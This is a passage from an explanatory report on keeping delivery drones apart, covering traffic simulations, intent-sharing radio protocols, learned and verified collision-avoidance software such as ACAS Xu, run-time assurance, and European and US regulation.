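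In the centralised design, one authority assigned each flight a height and departure time that removed its conflicts, and drones did not avoid each other in the air. The decentralised design had no such planning, and drones changed speed or height when they detected a conflict. The hybrid design combined central planning with avoidance in the air. The required separation was 32 metres horizontally and 25 feet (7.6 metres) vertically, and the look-ahead time was 10 seconds.

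| | Centralised | Hybrid | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per flight | Fewest | Slightly more | Most, by about ten times in heavy traffic |
| Losses of separation | Similar to decentralised | Fewest | Slightly more than centralised in the heaviest traffic |
| Average delay | Low | Highest, rising quickly with traffic | Low, rising slightly |
| Spread of delay between flights | Uneven | Most uneven in heavy traffic | Most even |
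| Extra losses of separation with rogue aircraft | Similar to decentralised | Fewest | Similar to centralised, but more variable |

The decentralised drones had far more conflicts than the centralised ones, but they resolved enough of them in flight that both had about the same number of losses of separation. Conflict counts are therefore a poor measure of danger when comparing the two approaches.

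The hybrid was the safest, partly because of a routing choice unrelated to who was in control. Its planner sent traffic around the centre on a ring road, where drones flew in the same direction at similar speeds. At the peak, central streets had about half as many drones as in the other designs. When Veytia and colleagues allowed for this difference, the hybrid's lead narrowed. The hybrid also set aside half of its cruising heights for avoidance manoeuvres, which probably added to its delays. They write that it was safer partly because it gave up some efficiency and capacity.

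Wind made little difference to the decentralised drones. The centralised design had few extra losses of separation at 1 and 3 knots, but more at 5 knots, a light breeze. The simulated wind could speed drones up or slow them down but not push them sideways. In stronger wind, planning without avoidance might do much worse, as it did in the original project's Tubes design.

### One busy junction can block a network

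Drones flying above streets have little room to turn, so they slow down and queue instead. Aarts's master's thesis, *An Analysis of the Factors Influencing the Capacity of Constrained Urban Airspace* (2021), uses methods from road traffic research to model a grid of one-way routes at a single height.

Drones that follow each other along the same street have to stay the required separation S apart. When two drones reach a junction from streets at right angles, the second has to stay S√2 behind the first, about 1.4 times as far. With a separation of 50 metres and a speed of 15 metres a second, a junction can take 1,080 drones an hour from one street, but only about 760 if they alternate between two. The junction can therefore handle more traffic if several drones from one street go through before the other street's turn.

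Aarts found that the whole network can become unstable once a single junction reaches its capacity. A queue that grows faster than it clears will eventually reach the junction behind it and hold up drones that were not going to the busy one. Average density is then a poor guide to whether the network will remain stable, and limiting departures towards the busiest junction may help more than better avoidance software.

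### When drones have the wrong positions

In the large simulations above, drones mostly had exact information about each other. In practice, a position from satellite navigation can be several metres off, which matters far more when aircraft are kept 50 metres apart than when airliners are kept 5 nautical miles apart.

Rahman and colleagues simulated such errors for pairs of drones, running each set-up 50,000 times with one in five position updates lost. In the hardest case, both drones flew at 20 knots (37 km/h) on headings two degrees apart, on course for an exact collision. With position errors, MVP kept them at least 50 metres apart in more than 98 per cent of runs. The velocity-obstacle method, which makes the smallest change that should end the conflict, failed in about 96 per cent.

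The position errors in those runs may have been smaller than intended. The paper describes positions as accurate to within 30 metres 95 per cent of the time, but the standard deviation it gives, 6.1 metres in each direction, would put 95 per cent of positions within 15 metres. A receiver that only just met the 30-metre figure would have errors about twice as large as those simulated.

A longer look-ahead time gives the software more chances to detect a conflict. For two drones due to pass 45 metres apart, the chance of failing to detect the conflict before they lost separation was 0.32 per cent with a 5-second look-ahead and 0.025 per cent with 7 seconds. But the two extra seconds also increase the distance each drone has to check by 40 per cent, which lowers the maximum density by 29 per cent according to the formula for theoretical capacity. A setting that suits a quiet suburb could therefore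 cause too many manoeuvres around a busy depot.

### Telling other drones what comes next

Drones could also radio their planned movements to each other. *The Effect of Intent on Conflict Detection and Resolution* found that using this information as well as current positions improved safety in simulations of dense drone traffic. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) reports that current detect and avoid standards for these aircraft rely on position and speed alone.

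Sabet (2026), *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, describes a radio protocol for this purpose. Ten times a second, each drone broadcasts its position, what it plans to do over the next few seconds and how reliable its information is. It sends separate messages when it needs an agreement, for example about which drone will yield or land first. These agreements expire quickly, so a drone does not keep relying on one after losing contact.

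Six drones carried the radios in flight. Sabet combined such flights with simulated traffic, then used simulation alone for densities too high to fly. Reception fell sharply as more drones transmitted:

| Drones per km² | Messages that reached neighbours | Messages over 250 milliseconds late under severe interference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82–85% | 76% |
| 100 | 71–75% | Not stated |
| 150 | 55–60% | 91% |
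| 250 | 31% | 91% |

The severe setting itself imposed a typical delay of 250 milliseconds, which largely explains the last column. Without it, hardly any messages were late, even at 250 drones per square kilometre, where lost messages were the bigger problem. At ten broadcasts a second, a drone would still receive about three a second from each neighbour if the losses were spread evenly, but a long gap between messages could leave it acting on an old plan.

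Sabet compared three arrangements, all with last-moment collision avoidance: planning with changes during flight, in-flight avoidance without radio, and in-flight avoidance with radio. At 50 drones per square kilometre, with many uncooperative aircraft crossing the area, there were 42 conflicts with those aircraft under planning, six under avoidance without radio, and none under avoidance with radio. The uncooperative aircraft sent no messages, but radio let the other drones coordinate their responses, so they were less likely to get in each other's way.

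The radio also helped drones keep track of each other when their sensors worked badly. At 150 drones per square kilometre, they lost track of a neighbour 201 times with the radio and 14,636 times without it.

The radio system did not make dense traffic flow faster. At that density, with good communications, it completed 853 flights an hour, compared with 1,152 for planning alone, even though planning held each drone for more than two minutes on average. Keeping drones apart at landing sites was harder still. In a badly disrupted case at 50 drones per square kilometre, the radio increased the closest distance between any two drones from 0.65 to 12.9 metres. At 150 drones per square kilometre, the closest distance was 0.45 to 0.71 metres even with the radio, which is less than the width of many drones.

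Sabet concludes that the system works at the lower densities, that its performance depends heavily on the situation at 100 to 150, and that it breaks down at 250. These limits apply to one radio and one set of avoidance software, and the simulated city interference was not based on measurements from a real city.

### Why Remote ID is a weak substitute

Most drones in the United States already broadcast Remote ID, which includes their position and speed. A drone can use another's broadcast to predict a conflict, but it has to assume the other will keep flying straight.

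Suppose drone B is following a road and will turn towards drone A's route in five seconds. Remote ID shows B on a safe course until it turns. If B also sent its planned path for the next few seconds, A could slow down before the turn.

Sabet points out that neither Remote ID nor ADS-B can carry a promise to yield or indicate how long the information can be trusted. The protocol also needs authentication, a check that a message is genuine and new, because a drone that accepts a fake promise to yield may fly into the other aircraft's path. In one test with fake messages, software with this check rejected all 166,744 of them, while a version without it accepted 163,874.

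Remote ID gives some help to a drone that has no other way to detect nearby drones, but some beacons have such a short range that the operator may get little warning.

### When two drones run different software

Two avoidance methods that each work well alone can fail when used together. In the earlier head-on example, drone A flies east and drone B will pass 10 metres to its north in 15 seconds. The required separation is 50 metres, so A's software moves it 40 metres south. Suppose B uses another manufacturer's software, which moves it 60 metres south to pass on that side, perhaps because B's destination lies that way.

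| Who moves | A's final position | B's final position | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m | 10 m north | 10 m |
| Only A | 40 m south | 10 m north | 50 m |
| Only B | 0 m | 50 m south | 50 m |
| Both | 40 m south | 50 m south | 10 m |

Either manoeuvre alone would have resolved the conflict, but together they leave the drones as close as before. Both drones would probably detect this and recalculate with less time left, and their new manoeuvres could cancel out again.

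One remedy is implicit coordination: all manufacturers use the same rule for choosing which way to turn, climb or descend, so two drones make compatible moves without exchanging messages. *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation*, by the NASA-affiliated researchers Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio, proposes this for small drones because reliable radios and standard messages could make the aircraft much more expensive. The rule works only if both drones have roughly matching data about the encounter, and position errors can prevent that when they are heading for an almost exact collision.

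Explicit coordination avoids that problem by having drones agree over the radio, as in Sabet's protocol. But every manufacturer would have to use compatible messages, and the drones might not agree in time. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that drones may negotiate forever if each tries to stay close to its original course, so the rules need either a fixed order of priority or a limit on the number of proposals.

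A simpler option is to let only one drone manoeuvre. If A has priority and flies straight on, B's manoeuvre works. This loses the protection of both drones taking avoiding action, so B needs a way to signal to A that it cannot give way, and A needs a fallback if it receives nothing from B.

Regulators could test for compatibility by running every approved algorithm against every other one. Ten algorithms make 45 different pairs, plus ten cases in which both drones run the same one. That number is manageable, but there are 220 possible combinations for three drones and 715 for four. The large simulations described here compared methods or whole designs instead of mixing rival manufacturers' software in the same traffic, so they don't show whether different algorithms are compatible.

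### How today's traffic compares

| Traffic | Drones in the air per km² |
|---|---|
| Flytrex and Wing's shared zones, early 2026 | About 0.1 on average, by the rough estimate above |
| FAA field test, New York | Up to 0.5 over a whole operating area, and about 12 in one small part of another |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Forecast for Paris in 2035 | At least 29 |
| Veytia and colleagues, heaviest traffic | About 27 or 165 |
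| Sabet | 50 to 250 |

The Vienna figure is uncertain because the paper describes 8,290 drones both as the number in the air at once and as the number in each scenario. If all of them were in the air at once over about 50 square kilometres, the density was about 165 drones per square kilometre. If they instead took off over an hour and each flew for ten minutes, the density averaged about 27 per square kilometre.

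By any of these measures, commercial deliveries are still far below the densities at which simulated systems start having problems. An operator in Texas today therefore needs reliable detection more than protection from long chains of manoeuvres. It also means we cannot tell from today's safety record which method will cope with a hundred times the traffic.

### A test to find the limits

Researchers could find out when each approach becomes necessary by testing them all on the same traffic. They would start with recorded flights from several delivery areas, including the depots, then add flights in steps. At each density they would test planning alone, avoidance alone and both together, each with and without a central authority that limits departures. All versions should have the same height layers and routes, because otherwise a ring road could again make one kind of control look better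 than it is.

The simulations should include gusts, position errors and lost messages at the levels operators measure in practice, as well as crewed aircraft that do not broadcast. The drones should run a mixture of avoidance algorithms. The researchers would record losses of separation, delays and the domino effect parameter for the whole area and around the busiest junctions.

They would also need to set a safety target beforehand. Rahman and colleagues give the example of allowing at most one conflict in a million to bring drones within 50 metres of each other. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target takes three million independent conflicts without such a failure. That is far too many for flight trials, but feasible in simulation.

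Researchers could test the simulation against real flights at low densities. *The effect of a layered airspace concept* found that a model fitted to light simulated traffic accurately predicted the number of conflicts in heavy traffic. Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, offer a related method for estimating the theoretical maximum density of decentralised airspace. If either prediction failed when real traffic doubled, researchers would have to correct the model before using it to set traffic limits.

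If planning alone missed the target at 5 drones per square kilometre, for example, but met it when drones could also avoid each other, avoidance would be necessary from that density. If planning and avoidance together missed the target at 20, but met it with a central limit on departures, the airspace would need that limit from 20 upwards. These densities would probably differ between a suburb with one depot and a city centre where every route crosses the same few junctions.

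## Can learned deconfliction software be shown to be safe?

Good rules for twenty drones converging on one junction are hard to write by hand, so some researchers have software learn rules from simulated traffic. Anyone who wants approval for such software has to show that it is also safe in situations its training did not cover.

### Rules, tables and learned policies

Some deconfliction software follows fixed rules written by engineers, as in the ASTM exchange's overlap check, the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method and DAIDALUS. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) describes how DAIDALUS predicts aircraft paths and advises pilots how to avoid conflicts. An optimised table, such as the one in ACAS sXu, holds actions that a computer worked out in advance. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that a training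 program has adjusted until its choices score well.

| Type | Source of its decisions | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Engineers write them | Comparing flight plans in daily deliveries around Dallas |
| Optimised table | A computer calculates them from a model | ACAS sXu, with a published standard since 2022 |
| Learned policy | A program finds them by practice or by copying examples | Research, mostly in simulation |

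Today's drone traffic management does not depend on learned policies. Suppliers compare volumes using ordinary geometry, and most American operators avoid crewed aircraft using ADS-B positions. ASTM's standard lets each supplier choose how to search for a new plan, so learned software is allowed but not required.

### How software learns to keep drones apart

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to higher scores. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, applied it to two delivery fleets over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Their design has four main parts:

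- The state is what a drone knows: its distance to the next waypoint, speed, heading and acceleration, plus the distance, speed, heading and acceleration of nearby drones that will reach the next junction first.
- The actions are to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The drone makes this choice every three seconds and never leaves its route.
- The reward is a score for each step, mostly for staying clear of other drones.
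- The policy is a neural network that turns the state into a probability for each action. All ten drones in a fleet share one policy and pool their experience.

A drone loses a full point if it comes within 100 metres of another, and the simulator then removes both. Between 100 and 500 metres, the reward at distance d is

0.1 × [−1 + (d − 100)/400]

At 300 metres, for example, the drone loses 0.05 points. It gains 0.1 for reaching its destination and loses small amounts for delay and unnecessary speed changes. The designers set the same one-point penalty for a near miss and for still flying after 18 minutes, so the software learns to treat the two as equally bad.

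The network also estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it turns out better than this estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The training method discourages changing an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update, so that a few lucky runs are less likely to overturn what the network has already learned.

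The two fleets train at the same time but keep their policies private, as rival companies would. Each fleet therefore learns to deal with an opponent that is also changing.

### From simulated jumbo jets to delivery fleets

Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, believed they were the first to try this kind of multi-aircraft learning for air traffic control. They simulated 30 Boeing 747s that could change only their speed. In one scenario, three routes formed two intersections, and in another, two routes merged.

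Brittain and Wei reported resolving 99.97 per cent of conflicts at the intersections and all of those at the merge. These figures measure the share of aircraft that crossed the area without coming within 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) of another. At the intersections, an average of 29.99 aircraft out of 30 succeeded over 200 test runs, so two out of 6,000 failed, probably by coming too close to each other. The result was promising, but Brittain and Wei did not test any other method on the same traffic, so a simple rule might have done as well.

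Sharifi and colleagues did include such a comparison. They sent 20 drones along four routes of about 10 kilometres, with two merges and a final intersection. Fleet A's drones could fly at up to 45 metres a second and detect others at 1 kilometre, while fleet B's were limited to 30 metres a second and 750 metres. For comparison, they wrote a fairly capable set of rules that considers traffic on joining routes and drones both ahead and behind. After training, they ran 300 tests:

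| Fleet A / fleet B | Near misses per run | Drones finishing safely, out of 20 | Average trip, A | Average trip, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules / rules | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.9 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| Learned / learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.2 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Learned / rules | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes |

When both fleets used learned policies, there were 71 per cent fewer near misses than when both used rules, but trips took about a quarter longer. When both fleets had the faster drones, learned policies cut near misses from 0.53 to 0.30 per run and made trips almost 50 per cent longer. Sharifi and colleagues call the learned policies more efficient because they earned higher rewards, but a delivery company would probably care more about the longer trips. Nobody tested whether rules that made the drones fly just as slowly would also have prevented some near misses.

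With two learned policies, there was still about one near miss for every 12 hours of flying. The routes were deliberately congested and a near miss meant passing within 100 metres, so this rate is not a forecast for real deliveries. About three-quarters of the remaining near misses involved drones from different companies. It is unclear where they happened, because the paper's text attributes them mainly to the merges but its results table lists them all at the intersection.

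The safest combination was a learned policy in one fleet and fixed rules in the other, perhaps because fixed rules are easier to predict. But each learned policy had trained with the partner it faced in the tests. If a rival company updated its software, the policy would face behaviour it had never trained against.

Sharifi and colleagues also found that the results favoured the fleet with better drones. Fleet B's trips took 24 per cent longer than fleet A's under learned policies, but 21 per cent longer under rules, so most of the gap probably comes from B's slower drones. In a more informative comparison, using identical drones, the fleet with a learned policy took 9 per cent longer than the fleet following rules, so a company that adopted more cautious software could end up with slower trips than its rivals.

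The simulation also assumes that drones share their positions openly through Remote ID, although some real beacons have a much shorter range than these drones needed. It removes both drones after a near miss, which hides any further conflicts they might have caused. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems* points out that safety may suffer while the software is still learning. Training in a simulator avoids that danger, but the policy is then trained only on the traffic, wind and faults that its designers thought to simulate.

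### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known attempt to prove learned avoidance software safe involves ACAS Xu, the version of the system for larger drones. Its table of horizontal manoeuvres took up more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried that certified aircraft electronics would not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The 45 networks together needed less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

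Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine possible values. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

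A network trained to copy a table is easier to check than one trained by reinforcement learning, because each table entry gives a correct answer to compare against. But the inputs are continuous, so the network also has to give advice in situations that fall between entries, and that advice could be bad even if the network matches the table at the entries on either side. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no finite number of tests could rule out such faults.

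### How a proof about a neural network works

Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether those equations have a solution within given limits.

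To prove a property, a checking program searches a set range of inputs for one that would violate it. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole range, including inputs nobody has tested.

In an invented example, the only input x is the distance to another drone in hundreds of metres. The network has two units:

h₁ = max(0, 5 − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

The score for carrying on is h₁, the score for turning is h₂, and the network selects the action with the lower score. The proof must show that it always selects a turn when the other drone is within 350 metres. This property fails if h₂ is at least as large as h₁ for some x between 0 and 3.5.

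The first unit is always on in this range, because 5 − x is never less than 1.5. That leaves two cases:

- If the second unit is off, h₂ is zero. A violation then needs 5 − x to be zero or less, so x would have to be at least 5, which is outside the range.
- If the second unit is on, a violation needs x − 3 to be at least 5 − x, so x would have to be at least 4, which is also outside the range.

No violation is possible, so the property is true. If the property had required a turn at every distance up to 450 metres, the second case would have produced a counterexample, such as 420 metres.

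Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It starts from a trial solution in which some units break the on-off rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates tighter limits on each value, which can show that a unit is always on, like the first unit in the example. After splitting about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could often settle all the others this way.

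### What Reluplex proved

One of the properties says that if another aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer, the network never answers "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it checked, in about eight hours of computing. Results for the other properties were mixed:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
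| For a distant and much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" always scores below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| For a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network checked |
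| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network either continues that turn or answers "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

Reluplex also proved three other properties, each for a single network.

The 35 failures were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property was too strict to allow for this. A proof's usefulness therefore depends on which property is checked. The last failure was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and its developers planned to retrain it.

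Computers also round numbers. Reluplex kept its rounding errors small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee correct results. They showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One property took about 50 hours to check for a single network, and larger networks could take far longer.

### Checking the network and the aircraft together

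A network can satisfy all of these properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions. Their program calculated where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that led to the later positions. It repeated this until no earlier positions were possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, outside the system's range. If the aircraft got that far apart, the program had found a complete path from a safe start to a near collision.

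Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks to keep the number of cases finite. When they found a dangerous path with rounded values, they replayed it on the original networks to check that the danger was real.

The tests assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that turned immediately when told to, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, the program usually found a near collision within a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the network turned it back. In another, an angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the near collision, and the network's advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

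Most of the first failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the drone's speed. They proved the rounded system was safe if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, or roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h. Just below that range, at 964 feet a second (1,058 km/h), they found a near collision when the drone used the original networks. They also proved the rounded system safe for one fixed pair of speeds, about 220 km/h for the drone and 203 km/h for the other aircraft, but very few real encounters fit that case.

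These failures are strong evidence against the prototype networks, but they are not evidence that ACAS sXu, which uses a table, is unsafe. Some of the failures may not be caused by the compression. Bak and Tran suggest that in one case the system might need to start turning the drone sooner, before the other aircraft is within 18.5 kilometres.

### Newer proofs, and why many drones are harder

One response is to keep a table of the cases a network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Safety Nets, which combine compressed ACAS Xu networks with a lookup table that makes their output provably correct. For example, engineers could run the network on every entry in the original table and store the entries it gets wrong. The network reproduces most entries correctly, so the combined system needs much less memory than the full table. But "correct" here means that the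 system agrees with the original table, so any bad advice in that table would remain.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies verification to another kind of network, the convolutional network, which is widely used to recognise objects in images and could help a drone's camera find other aircraft. It is harder to specify exactly what such a network should do, because "the picture contains a helicopter" is not as easy to write as a limit on a number as "the other aircraft is within 350 metres".

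Proofs are much harder to extend to Sharifi and colleagues' drones. Their network uses an attention module, which multiplies changing values together to decide how much weight to give each nearby drone. Fixing which units are on or off therefore doesn't reduce the network to linear equations, so the original Reluplex method cannot check it directly. Bak and Tran's method avoids that problem because it only needs to run the network, but the number of cases to check grows very quickly with the number of aircraft. Each extra aircraft adds at least two position values, a speed and a heading. If the program divides each into 20 steps, one more aircraft multiplies the number of combinations by 160,000.

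### Why testing alone is not enough

If a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in 10 million flight hours, the software would have to fly for about 30 million hours without a failure. This comes from the 3/n rule used earlier for deliveries, applied here to flight hours. A thousand drones flying day and night would need almost three and a half years. Negron of Wing gave a figure of 100,000 overlapping flights a month, and at that rate it would take 150 years, assuming ten minutes a flight. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

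The calculation is the same for fixed rules, but engineers who correct a fixed rule can often show which situations the change affects. Retraining a network to correct one mistake may change its output in any situation, so it is hard to justify counting hours flown with the old version. If those hours don't count, a company that retrains its network every month would never finish the test.

Simulators can produce 30 million hours much faster, but random simulations can miss rare dangers. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at the same height, and another 150 million in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation. Only about seven in the second set led to near collisions, and in those the drone never flew faster than 343 feet a second. Their backward search had found the one at 964 feet a second. Random testing estimates how often the software fails in a given mix of encounters,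 but a proof can rule out failures that tests might miss.

### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance is meant to remove the need to prove the learned controller safe. The learned controller flies the drone most of the time, while a simple monitor checks whether a second, verified controller could still keep the drone safe. If waiting any longer might make that impossible, the monitor switches to the verified controller.

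The simplest reserve controller brakes and hovers. If a drone flies at speed v, brakes at a rate b and has a monitor that checks every Δ seconds, then to stay a distance S from a stationary obstacle it must switch at

switching distance = S + vΔ + v²/(2b)

A drone flying at 20 metres a second and braking at 4 metres a second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the drone can travel another 20 metres before braking starts. To keep a required separation of 50 metres, the monitor must therefore switch at 120 metres. This assumes that the learned controller does not speed up in the last second. If two such drones approach head-on and both stop, their monitors must switch at 190 metres apart, because each drone needs 70 metres, including the delay between checks.

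Hovering does not help if a helicopter keeps approaching. The reserve controller would have to descend, starting when the helicopter is about 1.6 kilometres away to stay well clear, by the formula used earlier for helicopters. The monitor also depends on accurate position data for the other aircraft. Switching controllers does not help if both use the same faulty data.

A more serious weakness appears when many drones switch at once. Suppose drones follow each other 100 metres apart at 20 metres a second, and the first one stops. If each drone behind stops 50 metres from the one ahead, another joins the queue every 2.5 seconds. After a minute, about 24 drones are hovering in a line 1.2 kilometres long, which may reach back through the previous junction. Each drone was right to switch, but together they have blocked the route, and some may run short of battery.

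A reserve manoeuvre that is safe for one drone can be dangerous when its neighbours make the same move. If every drone at a junction climbs to the same emergency height, new conflicts arise. Engineers would need to verify the reserve controller for a whole group of drones, which brings back much of the difficulty they were trying to avoid. Giving the drones different emergency heights and having them resume one at a time would help.

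A cautious monitor may also take away the benefit of learned software. If drones at a busy junction often pass within 120 metres of each other, the monitor will keep taking over in the traffic the learned controller was meant to handle.

### Guidance in Europe and the United States

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. At Level 0 the system gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that has to avoid a collision within 15 seconds, while one person supervises a whole fleet, would probably be close to Level 3.

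EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA's page on the proposal, the rules set general standards for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act and are meant to maintain aviation's current level of safety. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

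Reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. EASA's guidance paper on AI first covers it in the third issue, which also covers Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) released that issue as a draft in June and took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance that may shape later rules, so it does not yet give drone companies a settled way to get a Level 3 system approved.

In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning in use. Much of the technical detail is likely to come from a standard that the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing together since 2019.

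Under conventional aviation software standards, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which is not possible with the individual weights in a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), therefore sets objectives for the training data, the learning process and the performance of the finished network. According to slides shown at an FAA meeting, the first issue covers only software that learns from labelled examples and stops learning before use. It also excludes the most safety-critical functions, those at levels A and B on aviation's assurance scale, which runs from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety).

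A network that copies the ACAS Xu table learns from labelled examples, so the standard could cover it if a safety assessment assigned its function level C or below. Sharifi and colleagues' policies would not qualify because they use reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue of the standard.

The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish a report in June 2027 on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

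### Where learned software could earn trust

Supporters of learned software can point out that the alternatives also fail. In Sharifi and colleagues' tests, the drones following rules had more than three times as many near misses. ACAS sXu does not prevent every near miss, and the hand-written velocity-obstacle method failed in most runs of Rahman and colleagues' hardest case. If a learned policy prevents more collisions than the best available rule, rejecting it because its safety has not been proved could lead to more deaths.

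That argument depends on a fair comparison with the best available rule. Sharifi and colleagues did not test their policy against MVP, which has worked well in much larger simulations and needs no training. Their drones could change only speed, whereas MVP can also steer around other traffic. So it is too early to say that learned policies handle dense traffic better than hand-written methods.

The strongest reason for doubt is that a learned policy can fail in situations nobody thought to test. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks could check them against a correct table, yet Bak and Tran still found near collisions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such table to be checked against, and its behaviour also depends on software that other companies may change.

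For now, learned software is easiest to justify where a simpler program can check every answer before anyone relies on it. EASA similarly holds that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. A supplier could use a learned program to suggest new routes and departure times, then run the usual overlap check before registering a plan. A bad suggestion would only waste a little computing time or cause a delay. Checking is harder in flight, because the checker has to predict what the other aircraft will do next and may have only a few seconds to reject a manoeuvre and find a safer one.

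## Who approves the services, and who answers when they fail?

Checking every route before take-off helps only if the checking software works, and in NASA's 2019 demonstration some suppliers' software apparently missed conflicts. Regulators need a way to test suppliers before drones depend on them, and to find out what went wrong after a failure.

The FAA currently has no certification process for suppliers. It accepts each one by letter for specific waivers or exemptions, and only then can the supplier serve drone operators, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Under the agency's review form, the *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, staff look at any combination of simulation and flight-test data. Suppliers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring must also submit a report from an accepted test harness (software that runs standard tests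 on a supplier's system), but the FAA does not expect to see the detailed results.

In August 2025 the agency proposed replacing this arrangement with Part 108, for operators, and Part 146, for companies that supply automated data services.

### When an operator would need the service

Published summaries of the proposal differ on whether operators must use a service supplier. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* calls it mandatory for flights beyond visual line of sight. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, says it is "not mandatory for all operations". *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that operators must use suppliers but may also be their own. Much of the confusion comes from failing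 to separate whether a flight needs the service from whether the operator has to get it from another company.

The need for the service depends largely on how many people are near the route. According to the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring would be a requirement for "several categories of operations". Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's summary, puts the threshold for strategic deconfliction at the third of five population categories:

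| Category | People near the drone | Strategic deconfliction | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile (1.6 km) | Not required | Stay 50 feet (15 metres) from people not involved |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | Not required | No unlicensed radio links |
| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Required | Same as Category 2 |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Required | An operating certificate |
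| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Required | Automatic avoidance of aircraft that do not broadcast |

A delivery drone over a suburb would nearly always need strategic deconfliction, while a drone spraying remote farmland would not. Two drones over farmland could therefore have overlapping plans without either operator knowing. In the simple model from the first section, two drones flying at the same height over 100 square kilometres come within 50 metres of each other about once in every 11 hours that both are in the air, and within a metre about once in every 540 hours. The proposal would allow that risk where wreckage could hurt few people.

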